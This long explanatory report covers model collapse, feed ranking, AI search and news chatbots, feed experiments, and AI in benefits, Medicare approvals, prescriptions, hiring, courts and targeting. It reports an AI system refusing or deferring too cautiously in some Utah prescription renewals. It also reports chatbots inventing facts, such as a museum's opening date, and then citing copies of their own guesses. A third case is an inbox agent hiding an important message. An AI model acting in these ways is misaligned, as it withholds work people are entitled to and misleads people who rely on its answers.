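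When AI models are trained on text written by earlier models, rare knowledge is lost first because that text can leave it out by chance. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain village, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes 1,000 new documents. The chance that none of them mentions the village is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%. In that case, the next model, trained on those documents, never learns of the village and cannot pass it on. Each generation loses thousands of other rare facts in the same way, while common ones survive.

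In that experiment, the new text replaced the old. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original data in each round, the models got only slightly worse. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues kept all the original data and added each generation's output to it. For a simple linear model, they calculated the error exactly. If new data replaces the old, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so the tenth model has ten times the error of the first. If the data accumulates instead, the first model's error is multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, a sum that never exceeds about 1.64. Their experiments with language models and image generators also showed no collapse when data accumulated.

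Later work found conditions that weaken this remedy. A developer with a limited budget may train on only a sample of the accumulated data, and Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found in *Collapse or Thrive?* that performance then declines slowly. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) showed in *Strong Model Collapse* that, for a simplified model, even 1% of synthetic data can stop a larger data set from improving the results. They also call this collapse, although a model that stops improving is very different from one whose output becomes nonsense.

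A runaway collapse from training on AI text now looks unlikely. Developers keep their old data, filter new text and train on model output that they have checked, and models have kept improving as AI text has spread across the web. Old data preserves what people have already written down, but it contains nothing about a software tool released last month, so developers still need a source of new facts.

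### How one false date can spread

Keeping the original data also doesn't stop a particular falsehood from spreading. For example, a small museum that opened in 1923 might have its website down when someone asks a chatbot for the opening year. The model has no reliable memory of the museum, so it guesses 1932. A travel blogger then copies the answer without saying where it came from.

A month later, another person asks the same question. This time the chatbot searches the web, finds the blog post and answers 1932, with a link. The link makes the claim look better supported, but the only evidence for it is still the first guess. Three more websites copy the date. When the museum's own page comes back online, the search finds four pages that give 1932 and one that gives 1923. A system that goes by the number of pages will choose the wrong year. Tracing each claim to its origin would show that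 1932 came from a single guess and 1923 from the museum's own records.

If a developer then collects these pages as training data, the next model may learn the false date and repeat it without searching. People copied each other's mistakes long before AI, but here the same system can both make the mistake and later cite it as evidence. The museum can ask the four websites to correct their pages, and retrieval systems should pick up the changes on their next visit. The museum has no similar way to correct a model that has already learned the date, and copies of that model may stay in use for years.

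## Who or what decides which information reaches whom?

An error on a web page does little harm if nobody sees it, and AI systems now choose many of the pages, posts and answers that people see. Editors still pick the stories for a newspaper's website, but fewer people go there for news. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), which draws on surveys in 48 countries and territories, found that for the first time more people get news from social media and video networks (54%) than from television (52%) or news organizations' own websites and apps (51%). For 12% of people, these networks are the only source of news, so most of the news they see comes through ranking algorithms.

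### How a feed is ranked

X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its "For You" feed, which makes the steps easier to follow than on most platforms. According to X (2026), the feed combines posts from accounts the user follows with posts that a model finds elsewhere on the platform. ByteByteGo's *The Algorithm That Powers Your X (Twitter) Post* describes what happens when someone opens the feed. The system looks up what they recently liked, replied to and reposted, and which accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts, adds data about each one, removes any that are ineligible, scores the rest and shows the highest-scoring ones.

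To score each post, a model based on the one behind the chatbot Grok estimates how likely the user is to react to it in various ways. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog article about the code, counts about sixty predictions, including whether the user will like the post, reply to it or block its author, and how long they will look at it. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight, a number that sets how much that reaction counts, and adds up the results. Reactions the company wants to avoid, such as blocks, can have negative weights.

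Changing a single weight can reverse the order of a feed. Suppose a much simpler system counts only likes and replies, and has three posts to show one user:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts as 1 like | Score if a reply counts as 10 likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's photo of a dog | 30% | 1% | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| A report on a school closure | 20% | 3% | 0.23 | 0.50 |
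| An insult aimed at a politician | 10% | 5% | 0.15 | 0.60 |

With the lower weight, the dog comes first and the insult last. With the higher weight, the insult comes first and the dog last, although the posts, the user and the predictions are all the same. (If a reply counts as 5 likes, all three posts score 0.35.)

Twitter's real weights in 2023 favoured replies even more. According to CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, a like counted as half a repost in a file from the code Twitter released that year, and a reply counted as 27 reposts, or 54 likes. These weights would give the insult in the example a score of 2.80 and the dog 0.84.

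The Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out in its analysis of the 2023 code that platforms change their weights often, and that Twitter did not seem to predict passive behaviour, such as whether a user would pause over a post. The institute welcomed this, because people pause over trashy posts that they would never share. If *A Like Is Worth 0.5* is right about the current code, X now predicts how long people will look at a post.

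People at the company decide what the feed will favour in general by setting the weights, but the scale is too large for them to choose what each user sees. In 2023, Twitter said its system ran about 5 billion times a day and took less than 1.5 seconds on average.

### From a list of links to an answer

A traditional search engine also ranks pages, but it leaves the reader to choose among them. In AI search, a language model writes a short answer from the retrieved pages and links to some of them. The ranking determines which pages the model receives, and the model then determines which of their statements reach the reader.

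Suppose someone asks whether the hospital in their town is closing. A list of links might show a local newspaper's report, a statement from the hospital and a page from a campaign group, each under its own name, so the reader can see who is speaking and may notice that the sources disagree. An AI answer might say only that the hospital will close its emergency department next year. This is quicker to read, but the reader will not know that the campaigners dispute it unless the model includes the dispute or the reader opens the links.

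When a reader stops at the AI answer instead of clicking on the newspaper's report, the newspaper also loses the chance to show them an advertisement or offer them a subscription. It gets at most a mention, even if its reporter supplied every fact.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) measured how often people stop at the AI summary. The researchers collected the browsing records of 900 US adults for March 2025, then used software in April to repeat their 68,879 different Google searches and see which produced an AI summary. About 18% did. The median summary was 67 words long, and 88% of summaries cited at least three sources.

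People clicked on an ordinary search result in 15% of visits to pages without a summary, but in only 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of those visits. People were also more likely to end their browsing session after seeing a summary (26%, compared with 16%).

The summaries may have caused only part of the difference. Google showed one for 53% of searches with ten or more words but only 8% of searches with one or two. Someone who types the name of a shop probably wants to visit its website, while someone who asks how long to boil an egg may only want a number. Some people who saw a summary would therefore have clicked less anyway. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan dealt better with this problem by comparing Wikipedia's language editions. They estimated a loss of about 5% of search visits, averaged over searches with and without a summary.

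### What publishers have lost

News publishers have lost far more search traffic than that. Visits from Google search to more than 2,500 websites fell by 33% worldwide between November 2024 and November 2025, and by 38% in the United States, according to figures from the analytics company Chartbeat reported by the Reuters Institute. Small publishers lost 60%, according to later Chartbeat data reported by PPC Land. Publishers expect their search traffic to fall by another 43% over the next three years.

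It is hard to say how much of this is due to AI answers. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) notes that Google turns off AI Overviews for some news searches, particularly about breaking news, and shows links to original reporting instead. Overviews do appear for searches about a story's background, so they probably compete more with explanatory articles than with the first report of an event.

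Publishers can also lose readers when a platform changes its ranking. Google Discover, a personalized feed on phones, sent 46% less traffic to the sites of the British publisher Reach in the second half of 2025. Reach's chief executive told investors that Discover was prioritizing video and posts by ordinary users. Publishers don't control these decisions, whether the AI system writes an answer or reorders a feed. If the lost visits force a local newspaper to cut reporters, AI search will have less to retrieve about that town.

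### How many people get news from chatbots, and how accurate it is

About 10% of people used a chatbot for news each week in 2026, up from 7% in 2025, according to the Reuters Institute. The share is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, and only 1% of people call AI their main source of news. Press Gazette noted that use was not rising in the United Kingdom or the United States. These figures cover standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT, so they leave out people who read news in a search engine's AI summary.

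People also use chatbots to judge the news. Among those who get news from chatbots, 42% ask follow-up questions and 33% ask whether a source is reliable. A chatbot can therefore influence which sources a person believes, as well as which stories they read.

In the same survey, 42% of people who use chatbots for news said they always or often click through to the original source. PPC Land reported 4%, but that is the share of all respondents, and only 9% of them used chatbots for news in the countries where the institute asked the question. The 42% is probably too high, since people may overestimate how often they check sources. Pew's browsing records suggest that people rarely click through to sources, at least from Google's summaries.

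For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, building on earlier work by the BBC. Journalists asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in 14 languages and judged more than 3,000 answers, many of which users would have had good reason to check.

The EBU reported that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Serious sourcing faults, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, were the most common and appeared in 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. If the four assistants answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 35%.

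The journalists work for organizations that compete with AI assistants for readers, so they may have judged strictly. The headline figure also combines faults of very different severity. Crediting a correct fact to the wrong broadcaster can count as a significant problem, although it harms the reader much less than an invented death toll. Such a misattribution does make the answer much harder to check. The EBU also found improvement since the BBC's first study, and OpenAI and Google have since released new models, so the error rates could now be much lower. Finding out would require repeating the study with current models.

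### What happened when researchers changed people's feeds

To test whether the choice of posts changes what people think, researchers have altered the feeds of real users. Many of these experiments measure affective polarization, the hostility people feel towards supporters of the opposing party. Researchers often measure it by asking participants to rate the other party from 0 degrees (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

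During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, on several large experiments. One of them, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), replaced some users' ranked feeds with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

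*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people become more extreme because they mostly hear from their own side. In a three-month experiment with 23,377 participants, Facebook ranked all posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics lower in the treatment group's feeds. Such posts fell to 36% of what these users saw, compared with 54% in the control group. Eight measures of attitudes, including affective polarization and belief in false claims, showed no measurable change.

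On X, researchers did find an effect. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feed without the company's help. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for political violence, and flagged posts that expressed at least four.

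The extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed for some users and added more of them for others. After a week, users who saw fewer flagged posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer than a control group did, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. In all, 1,256 people completed the study, and the researchers found no significant effect on how often they visited X or shared posts.

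### Why the results differ

One reason is that the experiment on X removed much more of the material likely to cause hostility than the Facebook experiment did. Political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw, and about 55% of those came from like-minded sources. Like-minded political posts were therefore about 4% of the feed, so cutting them by a third would remove little more than 1% of it. Most of the other posts that Nyhan and colleagues moved down were not about politics.

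Piccardi and colleagues admitted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political. Flagged posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the experiment, and the extension removed 91% of them, or nearly a tenth of the feed. The comparison is rough because it mixes medians with averages, but the difference is large.

The Facebook study could also have missed a small effect. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more, where a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. Stray, Baker and colleagues later found a change about a quarter of that size in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026). They tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US election. One ranking favoured posts with qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and another added news from credible sources.

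Taken together, the five rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.03 standard deviations, narrowing the gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the opposing one by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Daily use fell by about 20 seconds on Facebook but rose by about 20 seconds on X, so a less hostile feed does not always reduce the time people spend on a platform.

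The effect of a feed algorithm also depends on whether it is being switched on or off. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned US users of X to the algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks in 2023. 4,965 people completed the study. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect.

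Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow help explain this. X's algorithm showed more conservative posts and fewer from news organizations than the chronological feed, and users who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if the users switched back. Meta's users had similarly spent years with ranked feeds before the 2020 experiments, so a few months without one may have come too late to change much.

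This explanation is plausible but not certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers did not measure. The conservative shift also reflects X's algorithm in the summer of 2023, which may have little in common with other platforms' algorithms or with X's today. Neither switch changed affective polarization, perhaps because views on current events change more easily than feelings about a party.

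We think the experiments show that ranking can change political attitudes, though by small amounts over weeks or months. They don't show what would happen if a platform changed its ranking weights for everyone. Only a few thousand people in each experiment had a different algorithm, so politicians and news outlets kept posting for the ordinary one. If insults reached fewer people across the whole platform, some politicians would probably post fewer of them. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect, but nobody outside the platforms can easily test this.

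### Agents that read messages for people

A personal AI agent can privately filter what reaches one person. It reads incoming emails and messages, then decides which to show, summarize or put away. Spam filters have done a simple version of this for decades. An agent can also hide a message sent by someone the user knows, or leave out the important part when summarizing it.

Neither the feed experiments nor the Reuters Institute's figures measure how often such agents hide something important. The experiments did not involve these agents, and the figures cover chatbots that people ask questions, not software that monitors an inbox.

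Even a very accurate agent would be hard to check. Suppose a user receives 1,000 messages a month, of which 50 need their attention. The agent shows them 49 of these, along with 38 unimportant messages, and hides the other 913. The user has 87 messages to read instead of 1,000, but misses one that mattered, perhaps a change to a hospital appointment. If they checked 50 of the hidden messages at random, they would have only about a 1 in 18 chance of finding it. They would probably learn of the mistake only if the hospital phoned, or when they arrived on the wrong day.

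## Which decisions about people do AI systems make or shape?

AI systems now take part in decisions that delay people's treatment or stop their benefits. Such decisions are much harder to put right than a missed email, which people can usually ask for again. AI systems also help employers choose whom to interview, judges draft rulings and armed forces pick targets.

A person still signs most of these decisions. The table's last column gives AI's formal role, which understates its influence if that person nearly always accepts the software's suggestion.

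| Decision | What goes in | What comes out | Who signs | How a person can challenge it | Degree of absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to check a benefit claim for fraud (UK) | The application, compared with past cases | A flag for investigation | A benefits officer | Ask the department to reconsider | Assists |
| Whether Medicare will cover a treatment (US) | Medical records and coverage rules | An approval or a proposed refusal | A clinician, for refusals | Resubmit the request, or appeal once Medicare refuses the bill | Decides alone on automatic approvals; at most decides subject to review on refusals |
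| Whether to prescribe an acne treatment (Utah) | Photographs of the face and clinical data | A prescription from a fixed list | A physician at first, later nobody | See a doctor instead, or sue over harm | Moves from deciding subject to review to deciding alone |
| Whom to interview for a job | A résumé and a job posting | A score or a ranking | A recruiter | Usually only by complaint or lawsuit | Assists, or mediates if recruiters read only the top of the list |
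| How to rule in a court case | A legal question or case documents | Research or draft text | A judge | Appeal to a higher court | Assists |
| Whom or what to attack | Images and other intelligence | A suggested target | A commander | Not at all before the strike | Assists, according to the armed forces |

### Benefits

Two of the best-known scandals in automated government involved very simple methods. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, used arithmetic and no AI. The benefits agency divided a person's yearly income from tax records by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

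Suppose someone was unemployed for half the year, correctly reported no income, and then earned A$26,000 in a job. Averaging those earnings over the year would show A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing, so they would seem to have hidden income while on benefits. The agency asked people to explain such differences and demanded money from many who could not. When the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

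Some people appealed and won. But the government neither challenged those rulings in a higher court nor stopped averaging incomes, so each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. The royal commission that investigated the scheme called it "crude and cruel" in its 2023 report.

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model that learned from past cases to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being wrong. The model was far simpler than today's foundation models. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International (2021), in *Xenophobic Machines*, reported that not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score, and that officials were not told why an application had scored highly. The authority often demanded the whole benefit back over a small mistake because it read the law harshly, which would have ruined families even if officials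 had picked the files by hand. It wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, and the Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was still using machine learning in 2025 to flag possible fraud in requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. In December 2024, *The Guardian* reported on an internal assessment that found the system flagged some groups disproportionately, with differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department replied that an official always makes the final decision. An official who checks carefully can prevent a wrongful refusal, but the person flagged is still investigated and has to wait for money they may need that week.

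### Approving medical treatment

In traditional Medicare, the US public health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, doctors rarely needed approval before treating a patient. Since January 2026, however, a pilot called WISeR has required doctors in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington to either request approval in advance for certain treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain, or have the bills for them reviewed before Medicare pays.

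A different technology company handles the reviews in each state. The doctor sends the company the diagnosis, recent notes, test results and the reasons for the treatment. According to the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the aim is to approve requests automatically wherever possible, usually within three days, but a clinician must review every refusal. The agency argues that the reviews protect patients from useless procedures and let doctors know in advance that they will be paid.

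A doctor can resubmit a refused request any number of times and discuss it with a reviewer. Only an unpaid claim can be formally appealed, so the patient must first be warned that Medicare may not cover the treatment, then have it and risk having to pay.

Outsiders know little about what the AI does in these reviews. Innovaccer (2026), the contractor in Ohio, told the state's doctors that it had tuned its AI to find specific information in patients' charts. Even if the software only searches, a reviewer who reads only the passages it found may miss the one that justifies the treatment. The digital rights group EFF sued the government and obtained records showing that Innovaccer warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished. The company said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready.

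The same records show that one request went unanswered for 83 days and that two of the companies issued more than 20,000 refusals in the first three months. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports, citing CMS's letters to its contractors, that 459 cases in New Jersey were waiting for a decision letter in early February. The contractor there said it had since fixed most of the causes. These are failures of administration as much as of AI.

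The companies also have a financial reason to refuse. CMS pays them for refusals that nobody overturns, based on what Medicare would typically have spent on the treatment. It cuts the pay of companies with low scores for accuracy and speed, but by only 5–10%, according to EFF. Suppose a company earns $100 for each of 1,000 refusals that stand. A 10% penalty would cut its income from $100,000 to $90,000, but 112 more such refusals would make up the loss. CMS can also expel companies from the pilot if they make too many errors, and that threat may therefore deter them more than the penalty does.

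Early figures from Texas suggest that clinicians there used their own judgment when reviewing requests. The Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) reports that about 62% of requests received approval at first and 84% after a physician's review, so physicians reversed roughly 22 of every 38 initial refusals. The first stage was therefore wrong, or lacked information, in more than half of the cases where it withheld approval. Private Medicare plans often approve more than 90% of requests, though for a different mix of treatments.

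The first study of the pilot's effects, described in Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), compared health records from the six states with those from the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients in the pilot states received steroid injections for back pain 15% less often than expected, and the other targeted treatments nearly 20% less often. The gap narrowed after the first three months. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, adds that use of treatments the pilot did not target did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the fall. The records include people who are not on Medicare, so the fall among Medicare patients may have been larger.

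The study can't show whether patients went without useless injections or ones they needed. It also doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because WISeR introduced the rules and the AI together. Some doctors may have stopped offering a treatment to avoid the paperwork, and they might have done the same if people had reviewed every request. A fair test would compare AI review with human review under the same rules.

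In May, the GAO concluded that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. Opponents in Congress have tried to end the pilot, but in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering a repeal. The pilot affects relatively few patients so far, although CMS has said it may add more regions and treatments.

### Prescriptions without a doctor

Utah has let AI systems issue some prescriptions. The state can suspend particular rules for a company for a limited time, and in 2026 it did so for Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne treatments to adults. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how review loosens in three stages. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician checks them afterwards each day. After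 that, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

The state has kept the possible harm small. The AI can choose only from topical treatments approved in advance, and it does not handle severe acne. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla Health from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm caused by the AI's output. Patients whom the app turns down can still see a doctor.

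Nolla Health says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases. The first stage of the pilot is too short to confirm that the system is safe. Even if physicians found nothing wrong with the first 100 prescriptions, as many as 3% could be unsafe in the long run, because a system with that error rate would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 100 right. The 500 patients in the second stage will give a much better estimate, but their prescriptions will go out before anyone checks them.

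In an older Utah pilot, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines, after checking the patient's answers. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months, when physicians still reviewed every case. For every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended renewing 720. The first physician agreed with about 655 of these recommendations and asked for more information about the other 65, and a second physician cleared all but about 22 of those 65. The AI passed the remaining 280 requests to a clinician, and reviewers considered it too cautious in about 87 of them.

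The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. More than two thirds of the state's medical board signed a letter asking that the pilot be suspended. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because the dose may need to change or a new drug may interact with the old one. A reviewer who sees only the information the AI gathered could agree with a renewal and still miss a problem the patient never mentioned. But a patient who runs out of medicine while waiting for an appointment can also be harmed, and agreement rates don't measure the benefit of preventing that.

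### Screening job applicants

Most hiring software compares applications with a job posting and gives the recruiter a score for each one or a sorted list. It does not reject anyone by itself, but it can rule people out before a recruiter has read their applications. Applicants rarely see their score or learn that they had one, so they have little basis for an appeal.

*Mobley v. Workday*, a US lawsuit begun in 2023, tests whether a company that sells applicant-screening software can be liable for discrimination. Derek Mobley and other applicants say Workday's tools screened them out because of race, age or disability. In May 2025, the court provisionally let people pursue the age claim together, and more than 15,000 have joined. The plaintiffs now want to represent much larger classes of applicants. In June 2026, a judge refused to dismiss the claims under California law.

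On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to reject those classes and break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that its customers choose which features to switch on and make every hiring decision, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the vast majority of the people who joined. Workday also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used the features and nearly 500 that did not.

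We think this last argument is weaker than it seems. People who got the job would have no reason to join the lawsuit, so the court would hear from applicants who were rejected or got no reply, whichever employers they had applied to. To find out whether the software made a difference, researchers would need to compare the success rates of all applicants with and without it. The argument does show how hard it is for applicants to prove their case, since a rejection looks the same whether software or a person made the decision.

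The court will hear both of Workday's requests on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate. Private cases like this one have mattered more since April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop pursuing discrimination claims based only on a practice's unequal effects (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*).

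### Judges and government agencies

Judges have used chatbots openly and, in some cases, without knowing it. In a 2024 insurance case, the US appeals judge Kevin Newsom described asking ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". He suggested that chatbots might help judges find a word's ordinary meaning, but the court decided the case on other grounds.

In October 2025, two federal trial judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, told the Senate that members of their staff had used AI to draft orders that contained serious errors. An intern used ChatGPT in one case, and a law clerk used Perplexity in the other. Lawyers in the two cases noticed the mistakes, and the judges withdrew the orders. An AI error in a ruling is therefore most likely to be caught when each side has a lawyer who checks the citations, a protection that someone representing themselves against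 a landlord or a bank may not have.

Courts have long used older statistical tools. COMPAS, for example, uses a questionnaire and a defendant's criminal record to estimate how likely they are to offend again, and judges in several US states have seen such scores when setting bail or sentences. Defendants can challenge the judge's decision, but the company that makes COMPAS treats the formula as a trade secret.

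The consolidated US federal inventory of AI uses for 2024, as first published that December, listed more than 1,700 uses, and agencies marked 227 of them as likely to affect people's rights or safety. One entry was the Hurricane Score, which immigration officers use to estimate how likely someone is to abscond while the government monitors them outside detention. The score is one factor an officer considers when deciding how closely to supervise the person. The inventory doesn't show how often officers depart from the score, so it is unclear whether the system only assists them.

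### Choosing military targets

Armed forces confirm that they use AI to find possible targets, and say that people make the decisions. In February 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that AI had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes in the Middle East that month. The software, part of a program called Maven, searches satellite and drone images for objects such as rocket launchers. Moore said a person checked its results at each step. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate".

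Israel's use of AI in its war in Gaza is much more disputed. The Israeli military said on its website in 2023 that a system called the Gospel helped it produce targets quickly. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and *The Guardian* published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers of a second system, Lavender, that rated how likely individual men were to be militants. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that its choices were often approved after very brief checks. They also said the military had checked a sample of the results and found about 10% of them wrong. At that rate, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people by mistake.

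The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts examine each target separately. These accounts conflict on the most important point, how much an analyst adds to the system's suggestion, and outsiders cannot resolve the conflict without the military's records. A person on the list cannot appeal, so any error has to be found before the strike.

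### Are people any better at deciding?

It is fairer to compare these systems with real decision-makers than with a perfect official. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that in a single Miami court, one immigration judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent out about 83,000 fictitious job applications and found that employers were about two percentage points less likely to contact applicants with distinctively Black names. A model that gives the same answer to the same file would at least remove the variation that depends on who decides the case.

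An AI system can also be more accurate than a human decision-maker. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on bail cases from New York City. Because they could not see what jailed defendants would have done if released, they compared judges who handled similar cases but differed widely in leniency. They estimated that following the model could cut crime by defendants awaiting trial by up to 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 42% without more crime.

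Dressel and Farid (2018) compared COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, with untrained people recruited online, who read a short description of each defendant. COMPAS was right in 65% of cases, and the pooled answers of small groups of these people were right in 67%. A formula using only age and number of previous convictions did about as well.

The bail study was a simulation, and judges don't have to follow a model's advice. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, by Stevenson and Doleac, found that giving Virginia's judges risk scores for sentencing changed some sentences but reduced neither imprisonment nor reoffending overall. One reason is that judges were more lenient than the scores implied towards young defendants, whose age made them high-risk in the model but less blameworthy to the judges. The judges may well have been right, because a sentence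 is meant to reflect blame as well as risk.

The best evidence on AI in actual use comes from hiring. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to an interview with a person or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters made the decision in both cases. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers, and more of them were still in the job a month later. But the jobs were alike and employers could soon see who stayed, whereas it is far harder to check whether an asylum or benefits decision was right.

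Consistency is also harmful when the rule is wrong. A harsh official harms the people whose cases they handle, and a colleague may notice that their decisions are different. Robodebt treated hundreds of thousands of people in the same way, so there were no more lenient decisions to compare with and reveal the error.

### Does AI damage the institutions that use it?

Some critics think even accurate AI systems do harm. Hartzog and Silbey (2025), law professors at Boston University, call current AI "a death sentence for civic institutions" in *How AI Destroys Institutions*. They argue that courts, universities and the press depend on people who learn from one another, question decisions and answer for them, and that AI systems erode expertise, cut decision-making short and isolate people from each other. They attribute these effects to the systems' design, so they think better behaviour by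 users would not prevent them.

For example, a benefits official who has to write out the reasons for 50 refusals may notice that a rule keeps disqualifying people who have just left hospital, and tell a manager. If software drafts the reasons and the official signs them, all 50 decisions may be correct under the rule, but nobody learns that the rule is bad. A junior official who has never had to write a refusal may also be unable to judge a draft. Tests of accuracy would not detect either problem.

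Hartzog and Silbey's essay reaches a much broader conclusion than this. Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praises the essay but thinks its case is about current generative AI, not every possible kind of AI. Polls have also shown public trust in institutions falling year after year, as a review on the legal site Jotwell points out, and in many countries the fall began long before chatbots. Robodebt ignored the tribunals without using AI. With WISeR, the older institutions have so far done much of what Hartzog and Silbey fear they will become unable to do. Doctors complained, the regulator warned its contractors, a lawsuit brought out the records and Congress voted.

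Another reply is that software can make an institution easier to question. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that anyone with access to a model can rerun a decision thousands of times with only the applicant's race changed, which is impossible with a manager. This addresses part of the worry about accountability, but not the one about lost expertise, and it works only if outsiders get the model and the right data. In the Workday case, the company says that the records handed over contain no ages, and that the plaintiffs' expert therefore did not analyse whether its tools treated older applicants differently.

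## What do AI systems coordinate between people, firms and machines?

Most of the economy depends on coordinating the actions of separate people and firms, unlike a court or a benefits office, which settles one case at a time. People coordinate mainly through prices, commands and agreements. Prices let buyers and sellers adjust to each other without talking. Commands come from someone with the power to assign work, and agreements are deals the parties make between themselves.

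AI can now set a restaurant's takeaway prices to bring in about as many orders as its cooks can handle, tell a delivery app's couriers where to go, and negotiate the restaurant's contract with its vegetable supplier. Machines also coordinate with one another in these ways, as when trading programs react to share prices or one coding agent gives tasks to others.

### How two sellers can end up charging more

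Suppose two online shops sell similar pens that cost them $1 each, and 100 people a day consider buying one. Economists often test pricing algorithms with a demand formula that gives a shop charging p dollars a weight of e^(4(2 − p)) and gives buying nothing a weight of 1. The share of the 100 people who buy from a shop is its weight divided by the sum of the three weights.

| Shop A's price | Shop B's price | A sells | A earns | B earns |
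|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $1.47 | 47 | $22 | $22 |
| $1.92 | $1.92 | 37 | $34 | $34 |
| $1.66 | $1.92 | 62 | $41 | $20 |

When both charge $1.47, neither shop can earn more by changing its price alone, so this is the competitive price. A single owner of both shops would charge $1.92. Customers would then pay 31% more for each pen, and about 21 of the 100 would stop buying.

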